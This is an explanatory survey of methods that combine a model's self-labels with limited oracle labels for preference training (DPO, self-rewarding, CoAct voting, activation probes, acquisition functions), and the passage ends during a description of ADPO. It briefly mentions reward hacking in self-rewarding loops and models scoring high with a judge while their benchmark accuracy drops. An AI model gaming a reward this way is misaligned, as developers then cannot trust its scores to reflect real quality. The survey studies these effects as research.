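# Combining self-labelling with active learning for preference data

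## The two ways to label preference pairs, and the idea of combining them

Developers usually train a language model first to predict text from a very large body of writing, and then to give more useful or safer answers. Much of this later training uses comparisons, in which a judge reads two answers to the same prompt and marks one as better. The prompt, the better answer (chosen) and the worse one (rejected) form a preference pair. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues note in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that such judgements are often easier to collect than expert-written answers.

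The label for a preference pair can come from the model itself or from an oracle. A self-label from the model takes only computing time to produce, but some self-labels are wrong. An oracle is a trusted source, either a person or, in many experiments, a stronger model or an answer key standing in for a person. Oracle labels take money and time, so a project can get only a limited number of them, called its oracle budget. Methods that combine the two sources have to decide which pairs to send to the oracle and which to use in training with only a self-label.

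### What training does with a pair

Most methods start from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a judge preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

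The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 4 about 98%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability, so comparisons show only how answers score relative to each other. Under this formula, even a careful judge will pick the lower-scoring of two nearly equal answers almost half the time.

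A reward model estimates the hidden scores. Developers often take a copy of the language model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and train it on preference pairs by minimizing $-\log\sigma$ of the reward margin, which is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, because the reward model is accurate only for answers like those in its training data.

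Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced to skip the separate reward model. Their starting point is that the penalized reinforcement learning problem has an exact solution. The best language model is the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with each answer's probability multiplied by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. This extra term is expensive to estimate, but the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, and there it cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model $\pi_\theta$ itself, with $y_w$ for the chosen answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one:

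$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The ratio $\rho(y_w)$ measures how much more likely the chosen answer has become since training began, and $\rho(y_l)$ does the same for the rejected answer. The loss falls as $\rho(y_w)$ increases relative to $\rho(y_l)$. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) attributes the method's appeal to its simpler implementation and more stable training.

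Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs where the model's current ranking disagrees with the label. The loss does not depend on who supplied the label. A wrong label pushes the model towards the worse answer, and the weighting strengthens that push if the model had already learned the correct order from other pairs.

### When the model labels everything

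In self-rewarding, the model both writes the answers and judges them. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, started with Meta's Llama 2 70B and two small seed sets: 3,200 human-written examples of prompts with good answers, and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer, which they kept only where the grades agreed with human rankings. After that, the process used no human labels. A fixed model wrote new prompts. The model in training wrote four answers to each prompt and graded each answer out of five, three times. The researchers averaged the three grades and paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, discarding ties.

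The first round of DPO used 3,964 of these pairs. The improved model then wrote and graded the answers for the second round, which used 6,942 pairs.

Self-labelling has no fixed limit on the supply of labels, but the model's errors feed back into its training. Suppose the model favours long answers or uses a faulty method to solve a certain kind of equation. It marks such answers as chosen, training makes them more likely, and the judge in the next round is derived from the one that made the mistake. The mechanism is simplest in a variant from *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), where the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model already assigns to it. Training on that reward makes likely answers even more likely, which helps when they are right but entrenches the mistake when they are wrong.

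Yuan and colleagues expected the gains to level off in practice. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) attributes the problem to the judge, because if the judge stops improving, its feedback stops improving too, and the model can drift into reward hacking, where it earns high scores without giving better answers.

### When an oracle labels a few

Active learning instead uses a small number of good labels and chooses carefully which samples receive them. In pool-based active learning, the current model determines which samples in a closed, unlabelled pool are worth an oracle label. *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) sets out the loop for preference pairs. Each round begins with a large random batch of prompts, and the latest version of the model writes two answers to each. An acquisition function, which scores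 how useful a label would be, ranks the resulting pairs. The oracle labels only the top-ranked pairs, and the model then trains on all the labels collected so far. With $B$ labels in total and $M$ labels per round, the loop stops after about $B/M$ rounds.

Active learning can take more computation for preference pairs than for image classification, where the samples already exist and need only a score. With preference pairs, the model may have to write two answers before there is anything to rank. Only the top $M$ pairs contribute to training in each round, so most of those answers go unused in that round. In *COACT*, Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) object that a tight budget buys reliable labels but leaves most of the pool unused.

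### Why the two fit together

The pairs that active learning leaves unlabelled are usually the ones the model labels most accurately. If a model is well calibrated, 45% of its self-labels are wrong on pairs where its confidence is 55%, so oracle labels are valuable there. On pairs where its confidence is 99%, the oracle would correct only one label in a hundred. Paying for oracle labels on those pairs is poor value, since using the self-labels instead adds very little error to the training set.

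Kozal and Woźniak (2023) argue in *Combining Self-labeling with Selective Sampling* that samples on which a model is already confident have little value for active learning, but are easy to add in bulk and unlikely to be mislabelled.

Combining the two methods depends on two conditions. First, the model's confidence has to track correctness, because pairs it labels confidently but wrongly go unchecked. Second, the active learner has to select pairs the model is uncertain about, and some active learners don't. One of the scores that Muldrew and colleagues use favours pairs with a large gap between the two rewards, on the reasoning that the model learns most from a confident mistake once the oracle corrects it. Under that rule, the active learner would send the oracle the same pairs that the self-labeller would label.

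### The combination before language models

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Cost-Effective Active Learning for Deep Image Classification*, had already combined the two methods for images. In each round, people labelled the images about which the classifier was least confident, up to 2,000 at a time for a set of celebrity faces and 1,000 for a set of everyday objects. Where the classifier was very confident, the method used its prediction as the label (a pseudo-label, the older name for a self-label). To keep errors from accumulating, the method raised the confidence required for a pseudo-label from round to round. It also erased all pseudo-labels after each bout of training and returned the images to the unlabelled pool, so a wrong pseudo-label did not become permanent.

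The pseudo-labels turned out to be good, with an error rate below 3% on the faces and below 5.5% on the objects. The saving in human work depended on the data:

| Target accuracy | Combined method | Active learning alone | Random choice of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 91.5% | 63% of images labelled by people | 81% | 99% |
| Objects, 73.8% | 78% | 93% | 97% |

Wang and colleagues also tested the two halves of the method separately, which is a more useful test of whether they complement each other. Adding pseudo-labels to randomly chosen human labels gave about the same gain as choosing the human labels well and using no pseudo-labels. Doing both worked better than doing either alone, which suggests that their benefits don't fully overlap.

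The results of Kozal and Woźniak are cooler. They worked with a stream, where samples arrive one at a time, and with nine classifiers that vote. If more than half of the nine are confident and the confident ones agree, the sample gets their label; otherwise it goes to the oracle while the budget lasts. A small simulation showed what can go wrong. With three classes of equal size, one of them easier to learn than the others, plain self-labelling let the easy class grow from a third of the training set to about 40%, even though the oracle was labelling the doubtful samples all along. The easy samples got in by the cheap route and crowded the rest. (Preference pairs have no classes in this sense, but easy prompts could plausibly crowd out hard ones in the same way.)

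Their remedy was a filter that rejects self-labelled samples from any class that has recently been over-represented. The full method was at or near the top on most of the four larger datasets but rarely came first on the four smaller ones. On a wine dataset, removing self-labelling changed the accuracy by less than the variation between runs. The filter sharply reduced the number of wrong labels, but in one setting this hardly changed the final accuracy. A combined method can evidently collect many more labels, and cleaner ones, without becoming much more accurate.

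The closest precursor to the language-model methods comes from robotics. In *SURF*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots from preferences between pairs of short behaviour clips, using a Bradley-Terry reward model that adds up the reward over each clip. The teacher labelled the pairs on which the predictions of three copies of the reward model differed most. Other pairs, drawn from the robot's past behaviour, received the reward model's predicted label if its probability exceeded 0.99, or 0.999 on some tasks. A threshold of 0.95, common in image work, did worse. Park and colleagues suggest that the threshold has to be higher when there are only two possible labels, which makes sense because a random guess already has a 0.5 chance of being right.

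On the Window Open task, SURF needed only 400 preference queries to match a robot trained on the true reward. In earlier work, the same learning method without SURF's additions had needed 2,500. Self-labels do not account for all of the improvement, because SURF also trains on randomly cropped clips, and on a walking task cropping helped with or without self-labels. The teacher was a program that used the true reward to choose between clips, so it never made a mistake.

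### One round of the combined loop

Xu and colleagues extend the idea to language models with CoAct, or co-active preference learning. In their experiments on two sets of math problems, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), one round works as follows.

1. The current model writes eight solutions to each of 1,675 problems, a quarter of the 6,700 in the training set. That makes 13,400 solutions.
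2. For each problem, a solution with the most common final answer becomes the chosen one, and a solution with the least common answer the rejected one. The share of the eight that agree with the chosen answer is its consistency score, which serves as the measure of confidence.
3. A threshold of four out of eight splits the pairs into a confident group and a doubtful group.
4. The oracle checks 300 pairs and reverses any that have the wrong answer marked as better. Half of the 300 are the most doubtful pairs. The other half come from the confident group, from problems that look unlike those the model is known to get right, in the hope of catching confident mistakes.
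5. The rest of the confident group keeps its self-labels. The model also writes new problems, using oracle-confirmed ones as examples, and the new pairs that clear the threshold join the training set.
6. The model trains on both kinds of label with a modified DPO loss, and the updated model starts the next round.

The main experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5, rather than a person, as the oracle and gave it the correct answers. This made it more reliable than the annotators most projects could hire.

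Step 5 drops doubtful pairs that were not sent to the oracle, so the loop does not use the whole pool either. How much it uses depends heavily on the model, and the weaker model, which has the most to learn, gets fewer self-labelled pairs. In the first round on GSM8K, Llama3-8B had 865 training pairs, of which the oracle labelled 300 and the model labelled 565. At least 810 of the 1,675 problems therefore contributed nothing. Qwen3-4B, which could already solve far more of these problems, had 1,792 pairs, five in six of them self-labelled. On the harder MATH problems, Llama3-8B and Qwen3-4B had 869 and 1,206 pairs respectively.

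## How a model labels its own preference pairs

CoAct takes its self-labels from a vote among the model's own solutions. Other methods have the model grade its answers, or use a few hundred oracle labels to train a cheap labeller for the rest of the pool. The choice affects the cost, the mistakes that enter the training set and the range of prompts the method can handle.

### Voting on the final answer

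Voting needs only a prompt. The model answers it $k$ times, with enough randomness in the choice of words to make the attempts differ. A short program then extracts the final answer from each attempt, such as the number at the end of a math solution. In symbols, the consistency score of an attempt $y$ is

$$C(y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{m=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\{\mathrm{ans}(y_m) = \mathrm{ans}(y)\}$$

The term inside the sum is 1 if the two final answers match and 0 if they don't.

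Suppose a model attempts a word problem eight times. Five attempts end in 42, two in 36 and one in 48, so these answers have consistency scores of 5/8, 2/8 and 1/8. The chosen response is picked at random from the five attempts ending in 42, and the rejected response is the attempt ending in 48. The two attempts ending in 36 are not used.

Suppose the vote favours 42, so a solution ending in 42 is labelled as better than one ending in 48. The label is right if the correct answer is 42 and backwards if it is 48. If the correct answer is 36, both solutions are wrong, and training on the pair teaches the model to prefer one mistake to another. The vote also counts only final answers, so a solution that reaches 42 through two errors that cancel out can still become the chosen one.

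Voting works when the model's wrong answers are spread out. If 40% of its attempts at a problem are right and the other 60% are spread evenly over a dozen wrong answers, the right answer will usually win the vote. The main weakness of the method is self-consistent errors, where many attempts reach the same wrong answer. If one misreading of the question leads half of all attempts to the same wrong number, that number will usually win. Sampling more attempts makes this more likely, because a larger sample gives a better estimate of the model's most common answer.

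### Training on votes alone

In *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested how much a model can improve by training on these labels without an oracle. For math, they sampled eight attempts per problem from Llama-3 8B and kept only problems where enough attempts agreed on the most common answer. They also had a related model write new problems, which needed no answer key because the vote supplied the labels. They trained for two rounds.

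The loss gives more weight to pairs with a clearer vote. The weight is the difference in votes between the chosen and the rejected answer, divided by $k$. In the example above it is (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5, while a pair with seven votes against one would get 0.75. This weight multiplies the DPO loss and an added term that directly raises the probability of the chosen solution. Using it instead of equal weights raised final accuracy from 62.6% to 63.9% on GSM8K and from 18.7% to 19.7% on MATH.

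The table gives the share of test problems solved after training, with one answer per problem. ZebraLogic is a set of logic puzzles.

| Source of the preference labels | GSM8K | MATH | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 41.2% | 14.5% | 11.6% |
| Separate reward model | 50.1% | 18.1% | 11.3% (one round) |
| Voting | 63.9% | 19.7% | 18.1% |
| Correct answers | 64.3% | 20.3% | not tested |

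On both math sets, training on labels chosen by voting came within one percentage point of the accuracy reached by training on correct answers. But the comparison doesn't isolate label quality, because only the voting runs included thousands of newly written problems. When Prasad and colleagues combined correct answers on the original problems with votes on the new ones, accuracy rose to 66.6% on GSM8K but only to 20.5% on MATH.

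The reward model did worse than voting, even though its developers had trained it on problems from GSM8K and MATH. It more often ranked a wrong answer above a right one. Voting produced more ties, which are less harmful because a tied pair has zero weight.

The ZebraLogic result calls for more caution. Only the test puzzles were public, so the model trained on them, without their solutions. Almost all the improvement came on easy puzzles, where accuracy rose from 40.0% to 58.2%. Accuracy on hard puzzles rose from 0.4% to 2.5%.

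The main drawback of voting is the computation it requires. Writing eight solutions per problem takes roughly eight times as much as writing one, and most of those solutions never enter a pair. If all eight reach the same answer, there is nothing to reject, so Prasad and colleagues sampled eight more with greater randomness to find a different answer. A weak model's solutions often agree too little. In the first round on MATH, only about 600 of the 6,700 original training problems produced enough agreement to use.

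### How closely votes track correctness

Prasad and colleagues measured the relation between votes and correctness with Somers' D, a rank measure that is 0 for no association and 1 for a perfect one. It was 0.80 on GSM8K, 0.68 on MATH and 0.92 on ZebraLogic. On GSM8K, it rose with the number of attempts, from 0.39 with two to 0.65 with four and 0.89 with sixteen.

These figures cover the chosen and rejected answers together. Rejected answers have few votes and are usually wrong, so part of the association between votes and correctness reflects the difference between chosen and rejected answers. Votes can help decide which labels to check only if a chosen answer with seven votes is right more often than a chosen answer with five.

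Xu and colleagues looked at chosen answers only, and reported Pearson correlations between consistency score and correctness for Llama3-8B after each of CoAct's four rounds. (A Pearson correlation of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line.)

| Test set | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| MATH | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
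| WebInstruct (physics) | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

These values are surprisingly high if each test problem is one data point. An answer is either right or wrong, while the score of the chosen answer can take eight values, from 1/8 to 8/8. Suppose the score is perfectly calibrated, so that answers with a score of 5/8 are right five times in eight, and suppose the problems are spread evenly over the eight values. The correlation is then the standard deviation of the score divided by that of correctness:

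$$\frac{\mathrm{sd}(C)}{\mathrm{sd}(\text{correct})} = \frac{0.286}{0.496} \approx 0.58$$

If every chosen answer with five or more votes were right and every one with fewer were wrong, the correlation between votes and correctness would still be only 0.87 on the same even spread of votes. A correlation of 0.97 would require the votes to cluster around one value for right answers and another for wrong ones, with a typical spread of less than one vote within each group. That is hard to believe of a model that solves 14% of MATH problems.

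The numbers would be easier to explain if they came from grouped data. If one groups the problems by score, computes each group's accuracy and correlates the eight accuracies with the eight scores, the perfectly calibrated model above gets a correlation of 1 instead of 0.58. Xu and colleagues describe a comparison for each test problem and don't mention grouping, so it is unclear whether they used it. In round four, the oracle found errors in more than four out of five of the confident pairs that CoAct had flagged as suspicious, which also fits poorly with a near-perfect relation for individual problems.

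On either reading, accuracy rises with agreement. But if the data were grouped, many labels could be wrong at every level of confidence despite the correlation of 0.97. The GPT-5 oracle's rate of agreement with the self-labels is easier to interpret. On the two math sets, it agreed with 86% to 93% of Qwen3-4B's labels and 78% to 83% of those from Llama3-8B, the weaker model, so about one in five of Llama3-8B's labels were wrong by the oracle's standard.

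### The model as judge of its own answers

In self-rewarding, the model grades its own answers, so the method doesn't need a final answer that a program can compare. Yuan and colleagues' grading prompt gives an answer one point each for relevance, coverage of the request, usefulness, clear organization and expert knowledge. The model writes a short justification before each score, and one preference pair takes twelve gradings.

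Such a scale is coarse. When Yuan and colleagues prepared examples to teach the model to grade, so many answers received a 4 that they had to discard some to balance the scores. Averaging several gradings helps separate answers that would otherwise tie.

Two rounds of training on these labels raised the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 9.9% to 20.4% on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 general requests where GPT-4 picks the winner. The model did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning. A judge that can't solve a problem may have little basis for telling a correct solution from a plausible wrong one. Voting, by contrast, can help because mistakes differ from one attempt to the next. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tries to address this weakness by having the model judge one reasoning step at a time.

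Judges also respond to features unrelated to quality. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) uses a grading prompt with instructions to ignore the order of the two answers, their length and the names of the assistants that wrote them, but instructions may not be enough to remove these biases. Order is the easiest to control. When Yuan and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare finished models, they showed it each pair in both orders and counted a tie if the verdict changed. A self-labeller could do the same with twice the compute. Length is harder to control because a longer answer is sometimes better.

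The log-probability reward in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* takes much less compute than prompting the model to write a verdict on each answer. It has its own length bias, because the log-probability of an answer is a sum with one term per word or word fragment. No term is above zero, so longer answers tend to score lower unless the developer corrects for length.

The accuracy of self-judging depends on the model and on whose preferences it has to predict. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) had models label pairs from three existing datasets and compared the results with the original labels. Two small models, Qwen 3 0.6B and Llama 3.2 1B, scored within two percentage points of chance (50%) on all three. The larger Qwen 3 14B reached 90% on Nectar and 71% on UltraFeedback but only 47% on HH-RLHF.

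Human annotators labelled HH-RLHF, while GPT-4 labelled Nectar and UltraFeedback. The larger model was therefore good at predicting another language model's preferences but no better than chance at predicting people's. Part of the difficulty is that annotators on HH-RLHF agree with one another only about 63% of the time. Automatic prompt optimization changed the accuracy of the small judge, Qwen 3 0.6B, by no more than 0.2 percentage points on any dataset.

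### A labeller trained on a few oracle labels

Galatolo and Beloucif label pairs using the model's activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes as it processes a text, instead of asking the model for a verdict. They start with about 500 pairs with trusted labels. For each answer, they record the activations at its last token (a word or word fragment) in three layers near the middle of the network. They then train a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the answer is the chosen one in its pair. To label a new pair, they run the probe on both answers and mark the one with the higher probability as chosen.

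The probe takes less than a minute to train on one graphics processor. Labelling 50,000 pairs as a separate step made preference training take about 70% longer, but most of that extra time would disappear if the same pass through the network were used for both labelling and training.

For the smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, Galatolo and Beloucif compared the probe with self-judging and with a classifier that they fine-tuned on the same 500 pairs. The table shows how often each labeller matched the original label.

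| Labeller | HH-RLHF | Nectar | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-judging | 49.6% | 49.8% | 50.2% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 56.5% | 85.5% | 57.2% |
| Linear probe | 57.7% | 75.3% | 62.1% |

The activations of a small model evidently contain information about preferences that is missing from its written verdicts. The probe is not always the best way to extract it, since the classifier led by ten points on Nectar. With a large model, a probe may be unnecessary for preferences like those in Nectar, where Qwen 3 14B's own verdicts were more accurate than either trained labeller in the table.

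An accuracy of 57.7% on HH-RLHF means that some 21,000 of 50,000 labels contradict the human ones, but training on them still helped. Galatolo and Beloucif compared models trained with DPO on the probe's labels with models trained directly on the 500 human labels. The probe's labels gave the better model in four of five cases, all except Qwen 3 0.6B. The probe-trained model won 47% of comparisons to 29% for Qwen 3 14B, but only 38.0% to 37.6% for Gemma 3 4B. When the researchers gave the directly trained models more human labels, those models overtook the probe-trained ones at between 1,000 and 2,500 labels, or two to five times the original 500.

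The result is weaker because another language model, Qwen 2.5 14B, judged these comparisons. The newer Qwen 3 14B had failed to recover human preferences on the same dataset. Galatolo and Beloucif acknowledge this tension. They had four people judge 250 pairs of responses, and these judgments agreed in direction with the automated ones, but the check covered only three combinations of model and training method.

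Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning*, use the oracle budget to train a labeller that writes out its grades. This proxy reward model and the model in training both start from Llama-2 7B, but they are separate copies, so the model in training does not label its own answers. The model in training writes four answers to each of up to 16,800 prompts. GPT, the oracle, grades a small selection of those answers from 0 to 5 with a justification, and the proxy learns to imitate the grading. The proxy then grades the remaining answers, and the best and worst answers to each prompt form a preference pair.

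The labeller needs training on bad answers as well as good ones. Chen and colleagues first considered using human-written example answers, but nearly all of those deserved high grades, and balancing the grades would have left less than a fifth of the data. Answers from the model in training vary more in quality and resemble the answers the labeller will later grade.

The active learner selected candidates for the oracle to label using a rule that spreads the labels as widely as possible. The rule represents each candidate as a point and searches for a set of points that leaves no other candidate far from a selected one. Its purpose is to cover the pool, so it doesn't use the labeller's uncertainty about each candidate.

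Using about 1,700 oracle grades, the proxy labelled about 15,000 pairs. When the oracle grades were selected at random, training on these pairs raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 3.2% to 4.3%. It also raised accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 43.1% to 44.1% with five worked examples in the prompt. Using the oracle's grades without a proxy improved results by less than 0.1 percentage points. The better of two versions of the active selection rule added 0.15 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.26 on MMLU over random selection, which is within the variation between training runs.

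The gain on AlpacaEval 2 was smaller with 4,800 oracle grades than with 1,700, even though the proxy was more accurate on held-out examples. Chen and colleagues suspect that noise in a weaker labeller keeps the trained model from exploiting the labeller's quirks. They did not test that explanation, and the differences are again close to the variation between runs. The experiment also covered only one round, so it did not test whether the proxy would stay accurate as the model's answers change.

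### Answers that cannot be put to a vote

Voting depends on extracting and comparing final answers. Eight essays on the same topic will be eight different texts, each with a consistency score of 1/8, so they all tie and yield no preference pair. For a request such as "Should I take this job?", a program could extract a yes or no, but a vote on that answer would ignore most of what makes advice good, such as the quality of the reasons and the attention to the person's circumstances.

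Prasad and colleagues suggest extending their method to tasks like summarization with universal self-consistency, in which a model reads all its answers and picks the one most consistent with the rest. This replaces an exact comparison of answers with the model's own judgement, so the biases of self-judging could return.

Agreement among a model's answers is also much weaker evidence on questions of value. Correct solutions to a math problem agree because the problem has an answer. If a model says eight times out of eight that someone should report a friend's tax fraud, the agreement shows that the model has a settled tendency, which is not evidence that the people it serves would prefer that answer. Xu and colleagues list CoAct's focus on questions with objective answers as a limitation, and the accuracy figures for its self-labels should not be applied to open-ended requests.

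For such requests, a labeller trained on oracle labels has one clear advantage over voting and self-judging because the oracle labels can come from the group whose preferences matter. The choice of underlying model may then be important. Galatolo and Beloucif examined PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries. In a model with only its initial training on text, the average activations for chosen and rejected answers differed clearly. The difference shrank or vanished in the released version, which had also been trained to follow instructions and match preferences. This suggests that ordinary preference training can remove the information a probe would need to represent a less typical group.

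In most of Galatolo and Beloucif's tests on PRISM, a model trained with 500 labels and a probe matched or beat one trained on the full set of human labels. They measured success by how closely the model's text resembled the answers in the dataset, a rough substitute for asking people what they prefer. They had no access to the communities that supplied the preferences, so they could not ask them to judge the results.

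## Dividing the pool by the model's confidence

After the model labels the pool, the next step is to choose which labels the oracle should check and what to do with the rest. Research on active learning mostly concerns the first choice and has produced several acquisition functions. Some select the pairs with the lowest model confidence for the oracle to check, and others select those with the highest.

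### Scores that rank pairs for the oracle

Predictive entropy measures how widely a model's answers to a prompt are spread. The exact value would require a sum over every possible answer, so Muldrew and colleagues estimate it from $N = 8$ sampled answers:

$$H(x) \approx -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta\big(y^{(n)} \mid x\big)$$

Entropy is high when each sampled answer is improbable, as happens when the model could respond in many different ways. The oracle receives pairs from the prompts with the highest entropy. This is a weakness for preference data, because entropy measures uncertainty about what to write rather than about which of two answers is better. A request for a poem has high entropy even if any reader could tell which of two poems is better. Long answers also raise the entropy score, because their log-probabilities tend to be lower.

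Preference certainty scores the pair instead of the prompt. It uses DPO's formula for the reward of an answer, known as the implicit reward:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}, \qquad g = \big|\hat r(x,y_1) - \hat r(x,y_2)\big|$$

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, $\sigma(g)$ is the probability that the model gives to the answer it ranks higher. Muldrew and colleagues send the oracle the pairs with the largest gap $g$, which the model ranks most confidently. At the start of training, the model is identical to its reference, so every implicit reward is zero, every pair ties, and the score carries no information. In their experiments, no selection rule had a discernible advantage after the first 128 labels.

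The two-stage method ranks prompts by entropy and then ranks pairs by preference certainty. In the summarization experiment, each round started with 8,192 prompts. The method kept the 2,048 with the highest entropy, generated two summaries for each, and sent the oracle the 128 pairs with the highest preference certainty. At eight samples per prompt, the entropy estimates alone required 65,536 summaries, or 512 for every oracle label.

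Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, look for pairs unlike those the oracle has already labelled. For each pair, they compute the gradient of each answer's implicit reward, which lists how much that reward would change with each of the model's parameters. The difference between the two gradients, $\varphi$, is the direction in which a label on the pair would push the model. The rule selects the pair with the highest score

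$$\sqrt{\varphi^\top V^{-1} \varphi}, \qquad V = \sum_{\text{labelled pairs}} \varphi\,\varphi^\top$$

The matrix $V$ records the directions that earlier labels have covered. Suppose a model has two parameters, and 100 labelled pairs have pushed on parameter A and one has pushed on parameter B, each by one unit. $V$ then has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. A new pair that pushes on A scores $\sqrt{1/100} = 0.1$, while one that pushes on B scores 1. The pair that pushes on B goes to the oracle, no matter how confidently the model already ranks it.

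Lin and colleagues prove that the score limits how far the model's estimate of the reward gap can be from the true gap. The proof applies to a very wide, fully connected network trained with an extra regularization term, and they argue that the result also holds for transformers, the type of network behind language models. A language model's gradient has billions of entries, so they take the gradient only for a small set of added weights (LoRA) and compress it by random projection to about 8,000 numbers. They also rescale every gradient to the same length, because long texts tend to have small gradients and the rule would otherwise favour short answers. They update $V$ after each selection, even within a batch, so that the batch doesn't fill up with near-copies of one pair.

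### Correcting labels and teaching the model

These rules differ because an oracle label can correct an error that the self-label would have put into the training set, and it can also teach the model something. The pairs that are best for one purpose are often poor for the other.

Muldrew and colleagues justify their preference for large gaps by the way DPO weights its updates. The weight of a pair is $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w))$. If the model gives one answer a 95% probability of being preferred, the weight is 0.05 when the oracle agrees and 0.95 when it disagrees, so a confident mistake gets nineteen times the weight of an equally confident correct prediction.

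The trouble is that nobody knows in advance which confident rankings are mistakes. Let $e$ be the share of them that the oracle reverses. The average weight at 95% confidence is then

$$0.05\,(1-e) + 0.95\,e = 0.05 + 0.9\,e$$

For a well-calibrated model, $e$ is 5%, which gives an average weight of 0.095. A pair with equal rewards has a weight of 0.5 whatever the oracle decides. By this measure, confident pairs are the better choice only if the oracle reverses more than half of them. That may be realistic for a small model early in preference training, and Muldrew and colleagues found that their rule selected many pairs the model had confidently misranked.

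Nearly tied pairs can be uninformative, because the weight multiplies the difference between the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities, which is small when the answers are alike. If two summaries differ by one word, the model's label may be wrong half the time, but correcting it changes the model very little. ActiveDPO ignores the weight and ranks pairs by this gradient difference, with a discount for directions that earlier labels have covered.

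Active learning alone trains only on the pairs it selects, so all that matters is how much the model learns from them. A combined method also trains on many self-labelled pairs, which makes it more important to use oracle labels where the self-labels are likely to be wrong.

### Selection compared with a random choice

Muldrew and colleagues tested their rules on two models with about 800 million parameters, using GPT-4 as both oracle and evaluator. In the film review task, the models had to complete a review so that it sounded positive, and GPT-4 compared each completion with one from the untrained model. In the summary task, GPT-4 compared each summary with one written by a person. The table gives average win rates over nine runs.

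| Rule for choosing pairs | Reviews, 256 labels | Reviews, 768 labels | Summaries, 512 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76% | 88% | 56% |
| Predictive entropy | 74% | 89% | 58% |
| Preference certainty | 82% | 90% | 60% |
| Two-stage mix | 81% | 92% | 59% |

Choosing pairs with large gaps helped most at 256 labels on the reviews, and by 768 labels random selection did nearly as well. Entropy alone was hardly better than random selection. Muldrew and colleagues recommend using preference certainty by itself, since combining it with entropy takes more computation and did not consistently give better results.

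A test on newer models did not reproduce this advantage. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied the two-stage mix to four models with between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters. The tasks covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, and several automated judges, including GPT-5, provided the labels. Selecting pairs gave no significant gain in win rate over choosing them at random, and each cycle of selection and training took about twenty times as long. Oh and colleagues suggest that a capable model's current answers are already informative, so a random sample of them gives a good training signal.

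They found one benefit of selecting pairs, which was on harmlessness. Gemma-2B sometimes collapsed when it trained on random pairs, and its scores on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another. With selected pairs, the average change was less than half a point. The collapses did not show up in win rates, since some models won more than 90% of comparisons by the judge they had trained on while their benchmark accuracy dropped by over 10 points. The gaps between random and selected pairs were much smaller for Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B.

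Xu and colleagues compared CoAct with a rule that they also call preference certainty and credit to Muldrew and colleagues, but their version sends the pairs with the *smallest* gaps to the oracle. The comparison is still a useful test of choosing uncertain pairs. After four rounds with Llama3-8B, this version reached 37.3% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 34.6% for random choice. On MATH it reached 11.1%, a percentage point below random choice. On physics problems it reached 14.5%, compared with 9.6% for random choice, but with only 156 test problems, that is a difference of about eight correct answers.

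Selecting the pairs a model is most or least confident about has not reliably beaten random selection when training uses only the selected pairs. This result doesn't settle whether a combined method should divide the pool by confidence, because random selection would leave doubtful self-labels in the training set.

### Keeping the self-label on confident pairs

Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, use the reward gap to divide the pool in two. Their method, ADPO (active direct preference optimization), compares each pair's gap with a threshold $\Gamma$:

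$$\text{label} = \begin{cases} \text{the oracle's} & \text{if } g < \Gamma \\ \text{the model's own ranking} & \text{if } g \ge \Gamma \end{cases}$$

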